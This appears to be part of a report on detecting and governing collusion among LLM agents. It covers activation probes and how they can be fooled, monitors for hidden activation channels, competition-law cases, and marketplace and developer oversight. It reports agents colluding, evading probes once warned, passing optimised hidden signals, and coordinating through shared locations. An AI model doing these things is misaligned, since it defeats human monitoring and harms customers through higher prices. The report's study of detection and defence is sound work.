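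A language model given only the table talk detected collusion well when it was told what to look for. Without guidance, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 40 blackjack games, including the 20 honest ones. With a description of the card-counting threat, it flagged 19 of the 20 colluding games and 9 honest ones. With examples of similar signalling, it classified every game correctly. With examples from the committee task, the probes' training task, it flagged 11 colluding games and no honest ones.

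### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

All the colluders in NARCBench had instructions to collude, and none of the honest agents did. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction rather than the agent's decision to collude. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this by adding agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them.

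A probe trained in the NARCBench way couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman then trained one with refusers among its honest examples, and it separated the two perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But the refusers' prompts contained a sentence saying they had declined. When the researchers removed the instructions and private messages and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61, so the probe had mostly been detecting what was in the prompt.

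Some trace of the decision seems to remain. In another version, every agent received the same instructions and chose for itself whether to join. A probe trained on those choices reached 0.73 after the same removal. It was still a weak alarm, catching 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Mohsin and Rahman also trained copies of the model on colluders' replies, to instill the goal without mentioning collusion in any prompt. The probe that relied on instructions separated these copies from copies trained on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. But at its old alarm threshold, it falsely flagged 21% of runs with the honest copies. The probe may also have responded to something else in the training replies, such as their tone.

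Timing can inflate scores too. A rule that flags any committee where someone votes for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote but cannot detect collusion before it. The same problem exists in pricing. An LLM seller's prompt contains past prices, so a probe trained on sellers from high-price and low-price markets could learn to recognise high prices, which anyone can see in the records.

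The experiment also shows the limits of reading only public messages. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. The best classifier that Mohsin and Rahman built from each member's public position caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the stronger probe caught 86%. Much of the probe's advantage came from detecting instructions that weren't in the public discussion.

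### Collusion that nobody asked for

Rose and colleagues tested their probes on agents that were not instructed to collude, which is closer to what LLM sellers do. In the task, which was similar to Cahyono's, agents could accept each other's unverified work, and they colluded in 229 of 480 rounds. Two of the five rules detected collusion better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.64, and the other three were close to 0.5.

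Claude Sonnet 5 found explicit reasoning about colluding in only 2 of the 229 rounds. That suggests the text is nearly useless, but it depends on which text the overseer reads. Sonnet read the agents' justifications and their later reflections. Mohsin and Rahman used episodes that the task's original developers had released, where agents openly discussed collusion in their messages to each other. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.89 there, while the probe was at chance. (It is also unclear whether all 229 rounds involved deliberate collusion or just poor judgement.)

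Monitoring can also work less well when agents know about it. When Mohsin and Rahman warned agents that a probe was monitoring them, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told colluders to evade it. Resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of the loss. Agents trained to evade a probe might succeed more often, but nobody has tested that in this setting.

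### Agents that pass internal states to each other

Some systems let agents exchange activations directly instead of writing messages, which is faster but leaves no transcript. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for these exchanges and tested it in simulated auctions where some bidders had instructions to keep bids low. In the hidden version, one bidder sent another a fixed set of numbers that the researchers had optimised to make low bids more likely.

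The monitor learns only from normal communication and applies three checks in order:

1. It measures how far the transmitted numbers are from those in normal messages.
2. It compares the receiver's bids with its bids in a matched auction where the channel was blocked or carried a normal message.
3. It breaks the numbers down into simpler features and looks for ones that are rare or absent in normal messages.

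The second check best connects a message with harm. Suppose a bidder would offer 100 or 120 with equal chance if the channel were blocked, an average of 110. After the suspect message, it offers 100 nine times out of ten, and the average drops to 102. The check scores the drop of 8 and adds a penalty of about 1.8 for how much the whole distribution has changed. Like the methods in the previous section, this check forces a change, but to a message instead of a price.

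The combined monitor had an average AUROC of 0.993 when sender and receiver used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones. Each of its three checks also did worse when the models differed. Different models represent information differently, so a translator has to convert the sender's numbers for the receiver. Kaur and colleagues tried three kinds of translator, and the monitor's average AUROC was between 0.851 and 0.857 with all of them.

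These scores count as successes both the hidden code and cases where bidders stated their intent in public text while the private channel carried a normal message, so they don't show how well the monitor finds hidden messages alone. The second check also needs a matched auction for every suspect one, which is much easier to provide in a laboratory than in a live market. Tests with up to 100 bidders gave AUROCs of at least 0.917, but each used between 2 and 12 held-out pairings of bidders and a single small model.

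### No test yet of coordination without a signal

Neither NARCBench nor *Beyond the Transcript* tested coordination with no signal at all. Rose and colleagues define collusion as requiring communication, but their definition includes watching another agent's past actions, so it would cover sellers that follow each other's prices. The colluders in NARCBench, however, always had a private channel. Kaur and colleagues' monitor inspects what passes through such a channel, so it would have nothing to inspect without one.

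Probes could miss tacit price coordination for two reasons. First, rules that compare agents' probe scores within a group need some honest agents for contrast. If two sellers both keep prices high and both score 1.9, the difference between their scores is zero, so the comparison would not flag either one. Second, a probe trained on secret plotting might not respond to a seller that keeps its price high because it expects a rival to follow, since that seller may have no secret instruction and nothing to conceal.

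The free-choice experiment suggests a better design. Researchers could give many copies of a model the same prompt and price history, then train a probe to separate the copies that keep the price up from those that undercut. A successful probe would only detect the decision to keep the price up. Researchers would still have to change what the rival does to find out whether that decision depends on the rival.

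### Observers without access to the weights

Reading activations requires access to the model's weights or to a machine running it. Rose and colleagues say this access is available to companies that run open models, evaluators who test a model before release, and providers that monitor their own closed models. A competition authority or a marketplace usually lacks it. When rival firms use models from different providers, each provider can read only the agents running on its own models.

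To get around this, each provider could run a probe and share only the scores, which is enough for the rule based on the highest score. Scores from different models wouldn't be on the same scale, so each model would need its own threshold. Even with one model, a threshold that Mohsin and Rahman set for a 1% false alarm rate on one task produced a rate of 2.5% or 4.0% on another. Honest runs from the new task are enough to reset the threshold.

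An observer without any cooperation from providers can still run the detectors for hidden signals described earlier on the agents' outputs. If firms hand over their agents' text, the observer can also have a language model read it, preferably giving the model a description and examples of the suspected scheme.

A platform can also change the agents' instructions, but this is imprecise. In the auctions of Kaur and colleagues, telling selected colluders to act independently reduced the share of very low bids by only 2 percentage points. A general instruction to all bidders reduced it by 29.5 points, but the receivers' bidding patterns moved just 3% of the way back to normal. Replacing suspect messages and decisions with ones from a matched normal auction, which requires access to the models, reduced the share by 47 points. This necessarily restored normal bidding completely, because the replacements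 came from the auctions used to define normal bidding.

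## What law and market oversight can catch

Tests on running agents can show that two sellers' agents respond to each other. Under competition law, whether anyone may act on that finding depends mostly on whether the sellers agreed to coordinate.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts read all three words as requiring some form of agreement. Two sellers that watch each other's prices and both keep them high don't break this law, even if each knows what the other is doing.

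The legal scholar Donald Turner gave the standard defence of this rule in 1962. He argued that a seller that considers how its rivals will respond is behaving as any sensible business would. A court couldn't usefully order it to stop, because the seller would then have to set prices as if its rivals didn't exist. Richard Posner objected in 1969 that a seller who raises its price in the hope that others will follow is in effect making an offer, which the others accept by following. Courts have mostly sided with Turner. But Turner's point about court orders is weaker for software, because a court can order a firm to change its pricing program and an auditor can rerun the program to check the change.

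Direct proof of an agreement is rare, so US courts also accept circumstantial evidence, but prices that move together are not enough. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit lists three kinds of additional evidence, known as plus factors: a motive to fix prices, conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. The court notes that the first two may prove little in a market with a few large sellers, who can keep prices high just by watching one another.

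That leaves little evidence to use against independent AI agents. Two LLM sellers that both charge 1.80 in the two-seller market have a motive to collude, and each passes up the extra profit from undercutting, but both facts are also true of lawful tacit coordination. The agents have exchanged no assurances. If one seller were forced to undercut the other and the rival then cut its price, that would show that their pricing is interdependent, but not that they had agreed on it.

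The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair methods of competition even without an agreement between companies. But in 1984 an appeals court threw out the Commission's order against makers of a petrol additive that had each adopted similar pricing practices. The court wanted evidence of either an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. A shop can easily give a business reason for using pricing software.

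### One software supplier, two rulings

Two federal appeals courts have ruled in cases about the same hotel-pricing software, which Rainmaker developed and Cendyn took over in 2019. Each hotel feeds the software its own prices and occupancy, and the software recommends room rates. According to both complaints, Cendyn has said that clients accept 90% of the recommendations.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (FindLaw), decided by the Ninth Circuit on 15 August 2025, guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip claimed that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, had raised prices. They had originally also claimed that the hotels agreed among themselves to follow Cendyn's software, but they dropped that claim on appeal. The court rejected the remaining claim because a licence to receive advice doesn't limit how a hotel competes. Firms may hire the same adviser, just as they may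 hire the same market researcher. If several hotels learn that their guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for late check-out and still have reason to compete.

The Las Vegas guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data in its recommendations to another, and the judges said such sharing might change their analysis. They also left open whether a firm restrains trade by handing its pricing decisions entirely to a third party. That question will matter for LLM agents that set prices without human approval.

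Guests of Atlantic City casino hotels brought the other case, which a lower court dismissed and the Third Circuit revived on 29 July 2026. These guests did allege that the software priced every hotel's rooms from a common pool of the hotels' private, real-time data, and that each hotel knew the others were taking part. The court accepted this as a plausible hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with Cendyn as the hub and an understanding among the hotels as the rim joining the spokes.

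The guests who sued the casino hotels had an unusually good argument for collusion. A casino hotel with an empty room loses a gambler as well as the room rate, so falling occupancy should have led at least some hotels to cut prices. According to the complaint, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while room revenue rose by about 22%. The judges could think of no explanation other than collusion for hotels that kept their prices up in this way. Software can keep prices up for another reason, which is that a program that has stopped experimenting can leave a profitable price cut untried, as many Q-learning programs do.

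The Third Circuit gave little weight to the hotels' ability to override the recommendations, since an agreement to fix prices is unlawful even if the parties sometimes depart from it. The judges distinguished the hotels from petrol stations that happen to use the same spreadsheet formulas, because the complaint alleges that one competitor's private data was used to set another's prices. They borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. Under that test, if a man named Bob may not collect every firm's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

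The ruling establishes only that the allegations, if true, are enough for the case to continue. Nobody has yet proved how the software uses the hotels' data. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the two appeals courts that the Supreme Court might take up, although it declined to hear the Las Vegas case in April 2026. The guests in the two cases alleged different things, so the conflict is smaller than the opposite outcomes suggest. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that such claims can survive early dismissal if the plaintiffs allege that rivals' private data was pooled, and fail otherwise.

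Some critics think this line allows too much. In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, the American Antitrust Institute argues that the Las Vegas ruling would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny, even though experts agree it can raise prices.

The two rulings have the same implication for independent agents. If two shops' agents run on different models and read only public prices, there is no hub and no pooled data. Shops that use the same language model are more like the petrol stations with the same spreadsheet, unless the provider uses one shop's data to advise the other.

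### A settlement and two state laws

RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, settled a case about pooled data with the US Justice Department in November 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice and National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* give the main terms:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may not use private data from competing properties, with limited exceptions.
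- RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from a lease still in effect.
- The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.
- It may not run surveys to collect sensitive information from competitors, or discuss trends based on private data at its meetings about the software.

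A monitor will check RealPage's compliance with its Justice Department settlement for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing case* (2025). RealPage pays no fine, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in May 2026, and a later Justice Department document refers to the final judgment as entered. A judge has also issued a final consent judgment against LivCor, one of the landlords, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026).

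These terms stop landlords from exchanging private information but still let them use public information. Under the later Justice Department document, an asking rent is public if the landlord gives it to anyone who reasonably presents themselves as a prospective renter. Two landlords' programs can therefore still follow each other's advertised rents, which is enough for tacit coordination.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, public or private, to influence a price. Two shops could be using such an algorithm if they give the same commercial model each other's posted prices. But using it is unlawful only as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another person into adopting the recommended price. The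 law's procedural change may matter more, because plaintiffs under California's competition law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. More cases should therefore reach the stage at which firms must hand over their software, prompts and logs.

New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only rented homes, but it requires less proof of an agreement. It targets software that collects rents or similar information from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends terms to a landlord. The law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations as having agreed not to compete. On a broad reading, the software it targets would include an LLM agent that reads other landlords' public listings and recommends a rent. The law would then come closer to covering independent agents than any other American rule described here. RealPage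 sued to overturn the law in November 2025, arguing that it restricts speech.

### Joint dominance in Europe

Article 102 of the European Union's treaty can apply even without an agreement between firms. It prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, which several firms can hold together if they act as one in the market. The European Commission (2026) confirms in new guidelines that tacit coordination can be enough to create joint dominance, and expects that the growing use of algorithms may lead to more such findings. The Commission adopted the guidelines on 3 September 2026 and has withdrawn its 2009 guidance, according to its page *Application of Article 102 TFEU*.

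An authority that wants to establish joint dominance from tacit coordination has to consider four factors:

1. The firms can easily reach a common view of how to coordinate, for instance around a focal point.
2. Each firm can see whether the others are keeping to it.
3. Departing from it wouldn't pay, because the others would respond.
4. Other competitors and customers can't upset the result.

These conditions closely match those under which economic theory predicts that tacit collusion is stable. For the third, the authority doesn't have to prove that anyone threatened or retaliated, and the prospect of a return to ordinary competition may be enough. It can also establish an abuse without proving intent, which helps when software sets the prices. The European Commission says that a third party's algorithm can make coordination easier even among dissimilar firms, which would otherwise struggle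 to find common terms.

But joint dominance is lawful until the firms abuse it, and the guidelines deal only with abuses that exclude competitors. The guidelines' account of dominance also applies to excessive-pricing cases, so an authority could try to bring one against sellers whose agents keep prices high. It would have to show that the prices were unfair as well as above the competitive level. The Commission acknowledges that enforcement against firms whose joint dominance rests on tacit coordination has been rare.

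The third factor could also exclude cases where customers clearly overpay. In Lee's experiments, LLM sellers seldom responded when a rival undercut them, and they seemed to keep prices high mainly because they had stopped experimenting. If undercutting would have been profitable, nothing deterred it, and the sellers arguably weren't jointly dominant.

| Rule | What someone must show | Independent agents reading public prices | Rivals whose supplier pools private data |
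|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | An agreement that unreasonably restrains trade | Not covered | Possibly covered, after the Atlantic City ruling |
| RealPage settlement | A breach of its terms | Not covered | Covered for RealPage |
| California's law | An agreement or coercion involving a common algorithm | Covered only with an agreement or coercion | Covered if there is an agreement or coercion |
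| New York's law | Knowing or reckless use of coordinating software | Perhaps covered, for rented homes | Covered, for rented homes |
| Article 102 | Joint dominance and an abuse | Covered in principle, rarely in practice | Covered in principle |

### Who could watch the agents

Monitoring is useful even where no law applies, because a marketplace or a developer can change its own rules without proving an agreement. How much an overseer can do depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. The more open the system, the fewer controls the organisation deploying an agent has.

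| Overseer | What it can see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Competition authority | Public prices and bids, and firms' records once it investigates | Short price wars, sellers' costs, and which sellers share a model |
| Marketplace | Every seller's prices, sales and timing | Sellers' costs, their agents' prompts, and sales elsewhere |
| Model developer | Prompts, reasoning and outputs on its own models | Agents on other models, and often the resulting sales |
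| Auditor before release | Behaviour in chosen test markets | Real partners, real prompts and later learning |
| Auditor after deployment | One seller's logs, and perhaps a copy of its agent | How the seller's rivals would react |

Competition authorities already monitor some markets continuously. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how electricity regulators routinely screen bids for signs such as coordinated withholding of capacity. The main risk is false accusations. Many of the markets that a screen flags may be free of collusion, so a public investigation could damage an innocent firm's reputation. A confidential request for cost data would avoid that damage.

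Marketplaces have the best data on outcomes, and they can run experiments without altering anyone's agent. For example, a marketplace could pay for a 5% coupon on one seller's product at randomly chosen hours and see how rival agents respond. Because the hours are random, a change in the seller's costs can't explain the response. The marketplace would still need to compare the size and duration of the response with those expected under competition.

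However, a marketplace may have little reason to look for collusion. In the two-seller market, the sellers' combined revenue per potential customer in each round is 1.39 if they compete and 1.40 if both charge the monopoly price. A marketplace that takes a percentage of sales would therefore earn about 1% more from collusion. It might still act against collusion to keep customers from leaving for another site.

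If two rival shops use the same developer's model, the developer may be able to compare what their agents wrote on the day both raised prices. But the prompts may contain costs and plans that neither shop would show the other, and firms may forbid the developer to read them. The developer would also have to keep its monitoring separate from its pricing advice. If it used one shop's confidential data to adjust the other's agent, it would be doing much the same thing the Atlantic City guests accuse Cendyn of. It could avoid this by having a separate team see the data and report only a warning.

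**Auditors** can examine a seller more closely than the others can, though a regret audit may require far more data than a shop produces.

Catching coordination also raises the question of whom to hold responsible. Idowu and colleagues point out that investigators can trace a human cartel's decisions to particular people, but would find it very hard to trace a collusive outcome to particular weights or training episodes. A developer can also make a small change to a penalised agent and redeploy it under a new name. Penalising the firm that deployed the agent eases both problems, since the firm keeps its identity and can choose another agent. It would be harsh to fine a firm for a reaction between agents that it couldn't have foreseen, but reasonable to expect it to fix the problem after a warning.

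Human cartels often end because a member confesses in return for immunity. Idowu and colleagues suggest offering similar immunity to the first AI agent that abandons a suspicious pattern and hands over its logs. They expect this to work particularly well against tacit collusion. That seems optimistic, because agents that never agreed to anything may have nothing to report, and rewarding reports could encourage false ones.

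### Certifying models before they set prices

The law struggles to reach tacit collusion after the fact, so some researchers want to prevent it by testing models first. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Riemer, Tosato and colleagues propose requiring models to pass a behavioural test before anyone uses them for market decisions. They argue that the alternatives fail, and support this with experiments on reasoning agents such as those based on DeepSeek-R1.

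In the first experiments, agents told only to maximise profit colluded substantially. Prompts meant to deter collusion either made little difference or raised prices further, to near the monopoly level.

Riemer and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning reveals collusion. They built a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal states as it ran. Changing the vector's strength moved the agents' prices and profits over a wide range. Seven language models then read the agents' reasoning and judged how collusive it was. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.025 with the change (p = 0.867). Riemer and colleagues conclude that regulators can't rely on reading the reasoning, and that certification is the only remaining solution.

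The evidence is weaker than this conclusion requires. A correlation of 0.025 with that p-value implies only about 50 data points, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.30. Steering also changes the model from inside, and even if the model's text doesn't reveal this artificial change, it might still reveal collusion that the model arrived at by reasoning. If one internal direction controls the price so well, an overseer with access to the model might be able to monitor that direction instead of relying on certification.

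The finding about prompts doesn't hold for every model either. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, prices in most pairings fell almost to cost. This suggests testing the instructions together with the model.

A more serious objection is that a certificate covers only one model, but prices depend on the combination of sellers in the market. In Lee's experiments, the same model could be part of a highly collusive market or an almost competitive one, depending on the other sellers. Ten approved models could fill a two-seller market in 55 ways and a four-seller market in 715. Testing each four-seller combination 20 times would take 14,300 runs for a single prompt, and a certifier would have to repeat many of them whenever a company released a new model.

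Passing a certification test would also be weak evidence of how an agent behaves after it has collected months of notes on its rivals, or if it recognised the test. Certification could even make sellers more alike, because if only a few large developers can afford it, more sellers will use the same models.

Riemer and colleagues accept that adequate certification would be hard to design. They also suggest that models steered towards competition might lower prices in markets where tacit collusion is already common among people. The proposal seems most useful as a minimum standard. If copies of a model reliably reach monopoly prices in a simple test market with an ordinary prompt, that is a good reason to keep it from setting prices, but passing would be weak evidence that it is safe elsewhere.

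### Rules that make coordination harder

A marketplace can reduce coordination without identifying who is coordinating. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that show a seller's products to more customers when the seller cuts prices.

The details of the rule matter in the two-seller market. Suppose the marketplace displays only the cheaper seller and picks one at random if prices are equal. The best collusive price is then about 1.80, and each seller earns 0.276 per round on average. A seller that charges slightly less gets all the customers and earns 0.552, so undercutting is much more tempting. But the punishment for undercutting is also harsher, because competition for the single place drives the price down to cost. The patience needed for collusion therefore rises only from 0.39 to 0.50, far below the 0.95 that experimenters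 usually give their agents.

Now suppose a seller that wins the place by cutting its price keeps it until a rival charges at least 0.30 less. After undercutting, the seller can charge just under 1.30. A rival could displace it only by selling below cost, so the seller can earn 0.283 in every later round, which is more than its share from collusion. Punishment therefore no longer deters undercutting, however patient the sellers are.

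Johnson and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion for a more general model. In theory, rules of this kind can help customers even when sellers are infinitely patient. In their simulations with Q-learning programs, the gains sometimes required rules that took past behaviour into account and treated sellers unequally. The drawback of unequal treatment is that a newcomer with a slightly better price wouldn't get the place. Customers also lose choice, and in the example they are about as well off with one seller at 1.30 as with two competing sellers at 1.47.

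Penalties for high prices are less precise. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning programs were penalized whenever they charged more than the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew, presumably because each program had a reason to price below the others. In a real market, the same penalty would also fall on sellers who charge more because they have higher costs or a better product.

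Limits on information make undercuts harder to notice or plans harder to announce. Idowu and colleagues give the example of container shipping lines that signalled price rises through public announcements. The European Commission made them stop publishing non-binding intentions. A marketplace could similarly remove free-text remarks from listings. It can't hide current prices from rival agents so easily, because an agent can look at the same page as a customer. A ban on using rivals' prices would also interfere with competition, because sellers often lower their prices in response to a rival's cut.

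Limits on sharing data can have the same drawback. The Third Circuit cites work by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better demand forecasts can make a firm more tempted to undercut its rivals when customers are willing to pay high prices. Rules that make forecasts worse could therefore reduce competition as well as collusion. The RealPage terms seem a reasonable compromise because they let the company learn from old data while keeping rivals' current plans out of each recommendation.

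Requiring sellers to use different models is harder to justify, because mixed markets didn't reliably have lower prices in experiments.

### Inside a developer's own systems

A developer that runs thousands of its own agents has more control than any outside overseer. It owns the logs and machines, can rerun the agents, and can intervene without proving anything to a court. The attack on Hugging Face showed that this control isn't enough if nobody looks at the agents as a group.

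A monitor that reads one transcript at a time may see a programming agent upload a small package, which is normal. The upload becomes suspicious only when fifty agents start using the same unusual package name. Developers therefore need a shared record of what each agent wrote and read, where and when. For every location, they can count how often one agent read what another had written and then changed its behaviour. This count helps distinguish coordination from similarity, because copies of an agent that choose the same location only because they are alike will write there without reading each other's text.

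Before a large run, the developer can list everything that more than one agent can write to, including caches, package repositories and logs of user activity. It can test whether the list is complete by putting a random string into each place that one agent can write to, then searching for that string in everything other agents can read. Outside websites are harder to list, as the activity on DSEwiki showed, but the developer can log outgoing requests and look for sites that many agents send text to. Giving each agent its own copy of a resource closes that channel, but it takes more storage and slows the work. If the agents are supposed to cooperate, the developer would have to keep some channels open and monitor them.

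Tan and colleagues used games between two copies to predict how often groups of up to 16 would collude. A developer could do the same with its own agents and exact prompts before starting a large run. It would need to test many pairs, because an event that is rare in pairs can be common in a large group. Suppose an agent looking for help has a 1% chance of finding what another agent has posted. If 64 agents post independently, the chance that it finds at least one of their posts is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%. The developer would have to run about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing one agent find the other's post even once.

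The 47% figure assumes that every searching agent has the same small chance. To check this, the developer should record which locations the agents chose as well as how often they met. Adding pages from an earlier large run to some of the pair tests would help show how agents respond to what many others have done. The developer should also repeat the tests without any rule against sharing, because such a rule can hide how readily copies coordinate, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6.
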